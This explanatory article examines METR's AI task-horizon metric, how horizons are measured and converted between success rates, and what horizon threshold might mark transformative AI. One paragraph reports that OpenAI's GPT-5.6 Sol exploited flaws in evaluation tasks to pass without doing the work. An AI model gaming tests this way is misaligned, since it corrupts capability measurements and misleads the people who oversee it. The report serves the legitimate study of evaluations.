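# Which task horizon and success rate would mark transformative AI

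## Task horizons, success rates and transformative AI

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, introduced the metric in March 2025 and maintains the main series of measurements.

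The longest measured task horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will automate programming, automate AI research, or become transformative, meaning that it changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To get a date, each forecaster chooses a horizon threshold, which is a task length, a success rate and a kind of task that together mark the milestone. Some set the length at a month of work and others at a year or longer, and the success rates they require range from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore predict dates that are years apart.

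### How METR measures a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed people doing them. The shortest take about a second, such as picking from four file names the one most likely to contain a password. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. The longest tasks take around 30 hours. Every task has clear instructions and an automatic scoring rule, and needs little knowledge of any larger project.

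For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same computing environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the tasks that take only a few seconds. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate the figure. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, defended the choice of people in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, arguing that timing random people would reveal little because they do not do this work.

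His interviewer, Daniel Filan, questioned that choice because someone who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as most people take to multiply two two-digit numbers, yet the equation seems harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. He tentatively suggested that what remains is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and that AI systems that do well on very hard exam questions have tended to struggle when a task requires many actions. A long horizon is therefore stronger evidence that a system can carry out many steps than that it can do any single difficult step.

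Using only successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes ignores evidence from failures. A failure after six hours, for example, is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. On the largest set of tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of roughly 460 human attempts after dropping the failures and the attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, put the failures back in and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent, while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent.

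Next come the agents. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. METR runs each agent several times on every task and marks each run as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what the human professionals achieved, so most partial progress counts as nothing. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

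p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β for each agent separately. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The formula is simpler when written as odds. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t) raised to the power β.

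For example, Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (59/15)^β = 4 and β is about 1.01. Because β is so close to 1, the odds of success are roughly 59 minutes divided by the length of the task. The curve therefore predicts that success declines gradually as tasks get longer, from about 94% of attempts at a four-minute task to 33% at a two-hour task and 11% at an eight-hour task.

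A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results.

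The curve is a simplification, and its flaws affect the horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that task difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons rose through the 2-to-30-minute range needed little improvement to do so, which is some reason for caution about a trend line that includes that range.

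In March, METR (2026) reported a related weakness in its own modelling choices. The logistic fit depends heavily on how agents do on very easy tasks. A few failures there flatten the whole curve, which tends to push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A forecaster who sets a threshold at 80% success may therefore start from an estimate that is too low by up to a factor of two.

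### What the number counts

In a note for METR on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors explained that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace at the stated success rate. The most common misreading is that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can run unattended for 16 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial. An agent may also run for days on a long list of small jobs and still have a short horizon.

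Because that definition specifies serial work, METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could share the problems and finish in an hour, as METR explains in the notes to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way. An example is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

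Task horizons also use a competent newcomer as the human baseline. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the code or the organization. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer roughly half an hour to an hour and a half, so an eight-hour horizon falls well short of the ability to do an experienced employee's day of work.

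A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. A calendar month has around 730 hours, so converting "one month" by the calendar makes the threshold more than four times as long as METR intends.

### Transformative AI

The concept of transformative AI is older than the horizon measurement, and it describes AI's effect on the world rather than the length of the tasks AI can complete. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has funded much research on AI risk. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, kept the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in her 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors, and roughly quantified it. World economic growth had sped up about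 tenfold over the course of the Industrial Revolution, so she had in mind software that would speed it up tenfold again if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Neither definition specifies a task length, because both concern what happens to society, and an agent's horizon is at most one cause of that. The same transition could come from a system that speeds up scientific research enormously but lacks many ordinary human abilities, or from one that does most office work adequately but no research. A single system's effects could also vary greatly with its running costs, the law, and whether laboratories, factories or power stations can keep up with it. Cotra's proviso about profitable use removes slow adoption as an obstacle but leaves the others in place. Anyone who names a horizon for transformative AI is therefore also proposing a theory of how work of that length leads to social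 change, and needs to defend that theory separately.

The "effective horizon length" in Cotra's report is roughly how much experience an AI system must go through in training before it is clear whether a change to it was an improvement. Cotra used it to estimate how much computation training transformative AI would take. Kwa and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of their own measure, but the shared word "horizon" can mislead. Cotra's values are not in human working hours, so they do not belong on METR's chart.

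### The parts of a threshold

Kwa and colleagues fully specified the threshold in their forecast: a task length of one work-month, a success rate of 50 percent, and software as the type of task. Many public claims leave out at least one of these parts. For example, "AI that can do month-long projects" gives the length but not the success rate or the type of project.

The success rate can matter as much as the task length. In the original data, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a one-month horizon at 80% is a much more demanding milestone than one at 50%. METR publishes both but no 99% horizon, which would require far more tasks, and cleaner ones, than it has. A threshold also depends on who or what judges success. METR relies on automatic checks, and in follow-up work it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people assessed the results as a whole.

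Horizons may vary most by the kind of task. The METR note on the method's limits reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through programs, are 40 to 100 times shorter. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. This is a problem for the whole approach because price should track the hours of work involved, and the METR author acknowledges having no explanation.

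Even software tasks vary in what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features of real work that benchmarks usually lack, such as unclear feedback, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, so messiness may delay reaching a threshold without stopping progress towards it. The test provides little evidence about work messier than anything in the suite.

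OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. These rates are well below what METR's chart would suggest for the strongest models.

Before METR made its measurements, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed rating a system by the time horizon at which it outperforms most human experts at most tasks, according to Kwa and colleagues' summary. His test compares the system with people instead of using a fixed success rate. It also covers every field in which experts work, so an agent could pass a one-month threshold for software and fall far short of a one-month threshold on Ngo's test.

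Some authors add conditions on cost and speed. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, defines a "superhuman coder" as AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer. It also requires that the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast. Task horizons don't measure cost or speed. METR gives its agents a budget of computation and time and records whether they succeed, so two agents with identical horizons may differ greatly in price and speed. This omission matters for claims about how AI will affect a company or an economy, though not for claims about what AI can do at all. An agent that completes a month of work for more than a month's salary replaces nobody, while one that does it overnight for a few dollars changes how much work people attempt.

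### Where measured horizons stand

In May 2026 METR estimated the task horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours" at 50 percent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent. Sixteen hours is two working days, a little under a tenth of a work-month and less than a hundredth of a work-year. The 80 percent horizon is about one fifty-fourth of a work-month. METR also warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

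The main reason is that METR was running out of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an explanatory web page, and METR says that none takes over 30. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, the estimate can shift considerably if the model completes one more or one fewer, or if several of the five happen to be on subjects that suit it. Any estimate above 30 hours depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, because there are no tasks that long. The longest tasks also tend to lack human timings, so their lengths are mostly estimates.

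These difficulties began well before May. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Shifts of that size matter little to a trend that spans several orders of magnitude, but they matter a great deal when judging whether a particular model has reached a threshold.

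Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether a model has reached a given threshold. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model exploited flaws in some tasks to pass without doing the work. Its 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If the threshold were a 50% horizon of one work-month, the model would have already passed it by the highest figure and fallen short by a factor of nearly 15 by the lowest.

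METR revised its measurements again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's news summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes new tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The May and June readings predate this revision, and the January changes suggest that old and new figures should not be plotted on one line without adjustment. The longer tasks address the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale, while the open-ended ones test work that the older suite mostly left out. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

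## One month, one year or longer

METR based its threshold of one work-month partly on an older idea in AI forecasting, that some abilities show only over long stretches of work and that AI systems will acquire those abilities late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used a version of this idea. In 2023 Richard Ngo used another version to describe what a system can do, and METR drew on Ngo's version.

### Effective horizon length

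The "biological anchors" in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) are quantities from nature, such as the computing power of the human brain. She used them to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Her main family of estimates relied on this formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is one second of experience at human speed. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. K and α are constants that turn the number of parameters into the number of data points the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds one data point lasts. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, H can be as short as a second. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that, at the other extreme, a single data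 point lasts several years.

Because H multiplies everything else, a model that gets useful feedback once an hour takes 3,600 times as much computation to train as a model of the same size that gets it every second. Cotra considered a model that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as people do, which she took to mean a horizon of one hour. Even a model with about three billion parameters, smaller than a mouse's brain, would need about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That would cost about $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

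Cotra thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years for a transformative model, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training computation ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H.

Customer service work has a short horizon, because calls last a few minutes and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Cotra guessed that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of paid work. But she thought that a single model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to transform the economy by itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had processed about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Evolution probably shaped the ability to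 learn over generations that lasted months or years. Training a model to learn equally well might require data points of similar length, since it could take that long to see which of two similar models learns better.

She also described two ways around the problem. People often reach long-term decisions through a chain of short inferences, so developers might train a model on the short steps and have it string them together. Supervisors who know which behaviour helps in the long run can also reward it immediately, as parents do with homework.

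In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra listed the potential for short-horizon training among her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. Later experiments in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* support her assumption that the multiplier varies a lot between training environments. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her report with introducing the concept of time horizons but no longer finds its forecast, centred on the 2050s, plausible. Her point about learning has held up better than the forecast and comes up in nearly every later dispute about how long a threshold should be.

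### Ngo's t-AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo proposed replacing that single threshold with a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo left open how long the AI runs and how many copies work on the task, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could nearly always do it with a tiny share of the world's computing power.

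| Time the expert has | Some of the things the AI must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognize objects, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Look up facts, answer questions about a short text |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, diagnose patients, write short articles |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
| 1 month | Found a start-up, write an operating system, become proficient in a new field, make scientific discoveries |
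| 1 year | Nearly everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that they can complete without understanding the whole, even though understanding the whole often helps. A system that beats experts at every part would then have little left to learn from longer tasks.

Ngo gave several reasons for measuring AI by time. Staying coherent over a long period is hard even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it moves from the situations in its training data. Long tasks also take more computation to train on, which is Cotra's point, and more calendar time, so developers collect fewer examples. Ngo presented these reasons as intuitions and regarded the framework's value as an empirical question.

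One reader objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. If an AI could do every existing job but could not learn a new one, people would still have work to do as new professions appeared. Ngo's argument for stopping at a year does not easily cover this case, because a surgeon's training is hard to divide among several people when the later parts build on what the same person learned earlier.

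Another reader doubted that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for AI. He had once spent a month or two working out how to think about a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and had invented concepts that let him answer questions about the design almost instantly. He expected language models to soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month, but thought they would need new algorithms to do a month of original work on lidar. Ngo replied that it would be much longer before AI could write a summary as good as one an expert had spent a month on. He accepted that AI would not become capable of all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to do so over a shorter period than people would otherwise guess. If the reader is right, AI could reach a one-month horizon, measured on well-documented kinds of work, long before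 it can do a month of original research.

### METR's case for a month

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing 167 working hours. The first was that, according to Ngo, a one-month AGI would necessarily outdo people at writing large applications and founding start-ups, which are clearly valuable, and at making new scientific discoveries. The second was that new employees begin to finish their induction and become useful after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn what it needs to know about an organization as a new employee does, then do work that depends on that knowledge.

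They then set the success rate at 50 percent, based on the intuition that a system able to do tasks of this length even half the time "would be transformative for our society". They mentioned that such a system might also have abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. Other forecasters have kept the one-month horizon but used a different success rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for instance, extrapolates to month-long tasks at 80 percent success, the point at which its author thinks AI research might start to speed up substantially.

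Ngo's list supports METR's threshold less than it seems to. His one-month AGI beats most experts at most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's forecast concerns an AI that completes half of a set of month-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a footnote, but argue that AI's abilities in different areas have tended to improve together, so a system with a one-month software horizon may be generally capable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that an AI that reaches the threshold could produce the start-ups and discoveries on Ngo's list. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which extends METR's trend to the same 167 hours, claims only that AI would be able to do a month of "low-context" software work, which requires little knowledge of a particular project.

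A half-hour horizon across nearly all intellectual work is a much higher bar than a half-hour horizon on a software benchmark, and the same presumably holds for a month. A commenter on Ngo's post expected AI systems to be automating huge portions of AI research by the time they could do nearly all relevant intellectual tasks of up to 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks, but Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research only at horizons of tens of hours.

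The argument from new employees does not depend on Ngo, but it supports a range of lengths. Kwa and colleagues cite a source in which induction takes from a few weeks to more than a year, and they add that employees often become useful midway through. METR also designed its tasks to need little context, so an agent could in principle reach a one-month horizon on similar tasks without learning how an organization works.

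Context also affects how long the threshold should be. METR found that contractors working on its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a month of work for an insider would take an outsider between five months and a year and a half, and a one-month threshold on METR's scale would be much too short to represent an employee's month. The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because an outsider has to learn the code only once. METR's argument from new employees implicitly depends on the gap having mostly disappeared by one month, but no measurement shows whether it has. As of March 2026, the one-month threshold was also more than five times as long as the longest task in METR's suite.

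*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, calls the month a "nice round number". It suggests that a more principled forecaster would work out which skills long projects require and what horizon shows mastery of them, but says nobody knows how to do that.

### Whether long projects divide

Cotra, who had joined METR by then, returned to the question in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She starts from how people divide work of different lengths. Several programmers can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple browser game is a little easier to divide, though whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments,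 and teams nearly always break up projects that take several work-years.

Longer human tasks therefore seem easier to divide. Cotra suggests that most software projects of many work-months may really be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would spend their 80 hours dividing up the work, others would do the parts, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to remember the whole project. The threshold for large projects would then be about two work-weeks, half of METR's month.

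Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that the task list doesn't capture, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers could do without that understanding "might itself be, say, a 2 month task". The AI would then need a two-month horizon, because planning would be the longest task. If planning always takes about a third of the total time, a three-year project contains a year-long planning task, and no fixed horizon is enough for projects of every size. If planning levels off at a few months, a horizon not far beyond METR's threshold would be enough. Cotra's figure is a guess about one case and doesn't show which is true.

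Cotra finds it unclear how far teams of agents will get in the near term, but she thinks dividing up the work might succeed surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and project management than human teams do. There is some evidence for this. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a very large game to a different system, all work that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people expected, even though METR estimated the time horizon of the strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, at only about 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that agents completed very large software tasks with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding when the results were easy to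 check.

A commenter on that post questioned whether such feats show a horizon of months. Agents may do well on these tasks partly because a giant team of people who knew little about the project could also do them. People searching for security flaws, for example, can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. The commenter thought the real horizon on such tasks might be "a few days or a week", and expected less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate.

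That reading fits the compiler example. C has a published standard and many existing compilers to compare results with, so much of the work of deciding on the parts and when each is finished was done before the agents began. The example is good evidence that agents can complete a project that someone else has divided into parts, but weaker evidence that they can work out the division themselves.

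Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. Counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but several hundred readers with a page each would finish within minutes. A work-year project that a dozen people could complete in two months would count as a two-month task. The two measures have given nearly the same results so far, because METR builds its tasks to be hard to divide and few of them last longer than a day or two. For tasks longer than a few weeks, the measures could diverge quickly. If an AI's team-time horizon rose from two weeks to two months, its solo horizon might rise from a month to several years, and it would then reach the one-month and one-year thresholds in quick succession.

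### The case against division

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by a programmer who helped create what became Google Docs, argues that someone who finishes one part of a large project comes away with more than the finished part. They may understand the problem better, have found a convenient way to test the code, or have a slight doubt about the design that, together with twenty others, will lead them to rethink it. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, only the code carries over to the rest of the project.

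He compares two of his own projects. Three people spent four months, or about one work-year, building the first version of Google Docs. The work was difficult in places, but they could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they arose without worrying much about long-term consequences. His later company, Scalyr, spent roughly 100 work-years over a decade building a system for analysing the records that large web applications produce. Fixing faults one at a time would have overwhelmed the team, so senior engineers learned to look at a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then several years pursuing it. He believes he could not have done this in 2005, and that some habits that helped on the first project would have hurt the second. He therefore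 sets his threshold for automating software engineering on the scale of the larger project.

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at how people run large projects. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook in stages over twenty years. He wrote the site, raised money, hired people, and changed course when something failed. On this view, he used many skills for shorter tasks, plus general skills such as planning and learning that work at any length, rather than a special skill for twenty-year projects. An AI would then need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks.

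Both accounts rest on a few examples, and they agree more than they first appear to. The Scalyr engineer learned to run large projects by running them, first at Google and then at his own company. He could already learn on the job, which is one of the general skills the AI Futures Project describes and the one that Cotra, in 2020, thought a transformative model would need. If AI systems acquire this skill, the step from one work-year to 100 may be short. If they start each task with only their training and some written notes, his comparison is a good reason to expect them to struggle with tasks much longer than a month. A benchmark of separate, self-contained tasks gives little information about whether AI systems can learn on the job, because it offers an agent few chances to benefit from earlier work.

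### Ten work-years, or no limit

Another way to choose a threshold is to ask how long a horizon people have, but METR's data do not supply a usable answer. The AI Futures Project points out that, by METR's method, the people in its experiments had a horizon of about one hour. They often gave up on tasks they could not solve quickly, which the project attributes to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay. The project also considers waiting until the trend reaches a human lifespan of about 80 years, or infinity, but finds neither very principled. A reader of the project's post suggested about five years, because many institutions plan over roughly that period. Political terms, degree courses and developing a car model all take about that long.

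A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued for a horizon of ten work-years. He reasoned that a software engineer may work for 40 years and, on a generous estimate, spend a quarter of that time programming, which comes to ten years of uninterrupted work. He would call an AI superhuman if it could complete tasks of that length at 80 percent success, because it would match the most that any one person could do. But he didn't think AI would need to get that far, and suggested in the same discussion that one month at 80 percent might be enough for a superhuman coder.

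Ten work-years is about 20,000 hours, or 120 times METR's threshold. It makes sense as an upper limit for an AI that replaces one programmer, but hardly as a requirement, since few programmers spend a whole career on a single task. Teams can also exceed it. Scalyr took ten times as many working hours, divided among several people. An AI company could likewise run many copies of a system, so the career limit matters only for work that can't be divided among them.

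METR argues that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon. If an AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least X percent, its X% horizon is infinite because it meets that rate however long the task is. Kwa and colleagues stress that this does not make it arbitrarily capable. Whether the horizon is infinite also depends on the success rate chosen. An AI that succeeded at 60 percent of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon.

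A member of the AI Futures Project offered the physicist a simple model of how a horizon could become infinite. Suppose that the quality of a person's work on a task after t hours is a + bt, and that of an AI's work is c + dt. The AI starts ahead, so c is larger than a, but the person improves faster, so b is larger than d. The person catches up after

t = (c − a) / (b − d)

hours, and that is the AI's horizon. To take made-up numbers, suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 2 points an hour. If the AI gains 1 point an hour, its horizon is 10 hours. At 1.9 points an hour the horizon is 100 hours, and at 1.99 it is 1,000. Once the AI gains 2 points an hour, the person never catches up. Small, steady improvements in how well the AI uses extra time therefore produce larger and larger jumps in its horizon, and an infinite horizon requires only that the AI use time as well as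 a person does.

The physicist objected that real performance, for both people and machines, rises more and more slowly and eventually reaches a ceiling. The project's member agreed but said that the model gives similar results with such curves. The physicist also argued that a finite system must have a finite horizon, noting that chess programs play far better than any person without solving infinitely long puzzles. This objection is weaker because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so a puzzle that no person could ever solve has no length. To have an infinite horizon, a chess program would only have to solve, at the required success rate, every puzzle that people can solve.

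METR's argument is sound by definition, but it doesn't give forecasters a specific horizon length to use as a threshold. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals eventually passes every finite length but never becomes infinite, so if AGI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The argument doesn't establish when that growth would start or how quickly it would accelerate. In a note on the limits of its method, METR warns that there is little data on this, and that changing one parameter governing this growth in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date of the first AI able to replace a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

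### What a three-year horizon would mean

The same METR note gives two things that a three-year horizon could mean. The AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it got as much feedback from a manager as the person would, or it could do the whole project with no feedback. The author says that there is no right answer, because METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a human, while most of the months-long work that people do requires collaboration.

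Three work-years are 6,000 hours. An employee with a weekly meeting works for about 40 hours before someone can point out a mistake or change the goal, so an AI in the same position would never have to stay on course alone for longer than a week. Without a manager, it would have to do so for all 6,000 hours, which is 150 times as long. An AI that does well with weekly corrections might do badly without them, and "horizon" could reasonably describe either ability.

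Extending the existing tasks to three years would not show whether an AI could do three years of real work. Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks also differ from real work in that the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Those conditions are fairly realistic for an afternoon of programming, but over three years customers leave, colleagues rebuild the software that a project depends on, and an early mistake can waste months of later work. Some of these problems already arise with a one-month threshold, since a new employee who becomes useful within a month has usually had someone to ask.

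## How horizons at 50, 80 and 99 percent success relate

Comparing thresholds set at different success rates requires converting one horizon into another, which depends on how fast an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's data show this decline fairly well around 50 percent but poorly near 99 percent, so curves that fit the data about equally well can imply very different 99 percent horizons.

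### Converting with METR's logistic curve

In METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, with h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the later version of METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of 5 makes β about 0.86. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 99^(1/0.86), or a little over 200.

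Small differences in the 80% horizon become much larger at higher success rates. If the 80% horizon is 4 times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is 6 times shorter, the 99% horizon is about 380 times shorter.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), of the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon, or T50, works like a half-life. The agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by another T50:

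success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T50)

horizon at p = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is then about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh (0.15) and the 99% horizon about a seventieth (0.0145). Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% success, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of steps, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the steps are independent, an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through one day's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through two days of similar work. Dividing the work more finely doesn't change the result, because six 10-minute steps carry the same total risk as one 60-minute step. If this model is right, agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, since a mistake that the agent later fixed would not fail the task.

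Ord drew his curve over METR's published charts and judged that it fitted some models better than METR's curve did and others worse. He preferred it as a starting assumption because it has one adjustable number instead of two. He had not compared the fits statistically and said someone should.

### One month, converted both ways

The table starts from METR's threshold, a 50% horizon of one work-month, and uses each model to convert it to horizons at other success rates. The logistic column assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

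| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Ord's half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | 33 hours | 54 hours |
| 90% | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 99.9% | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

If an agent completes half of all month-long tasks, the longest tasks it can complete with 99 percent reliability would therefore take a person between 48 minutes and 2.4 hours.

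A one-month horizon at 99% success would require a 50% horizon of about 34,600 hours (17 work-years) on the logistic curve, or about 11,500 hours (6 work-years) in the half-life model. Both figures are hundreds of times longer than any task METR has used. A one-month horizon at 80% would require a 50% horizon of only about five work-months on the logistic curve, or three in the half-life model.

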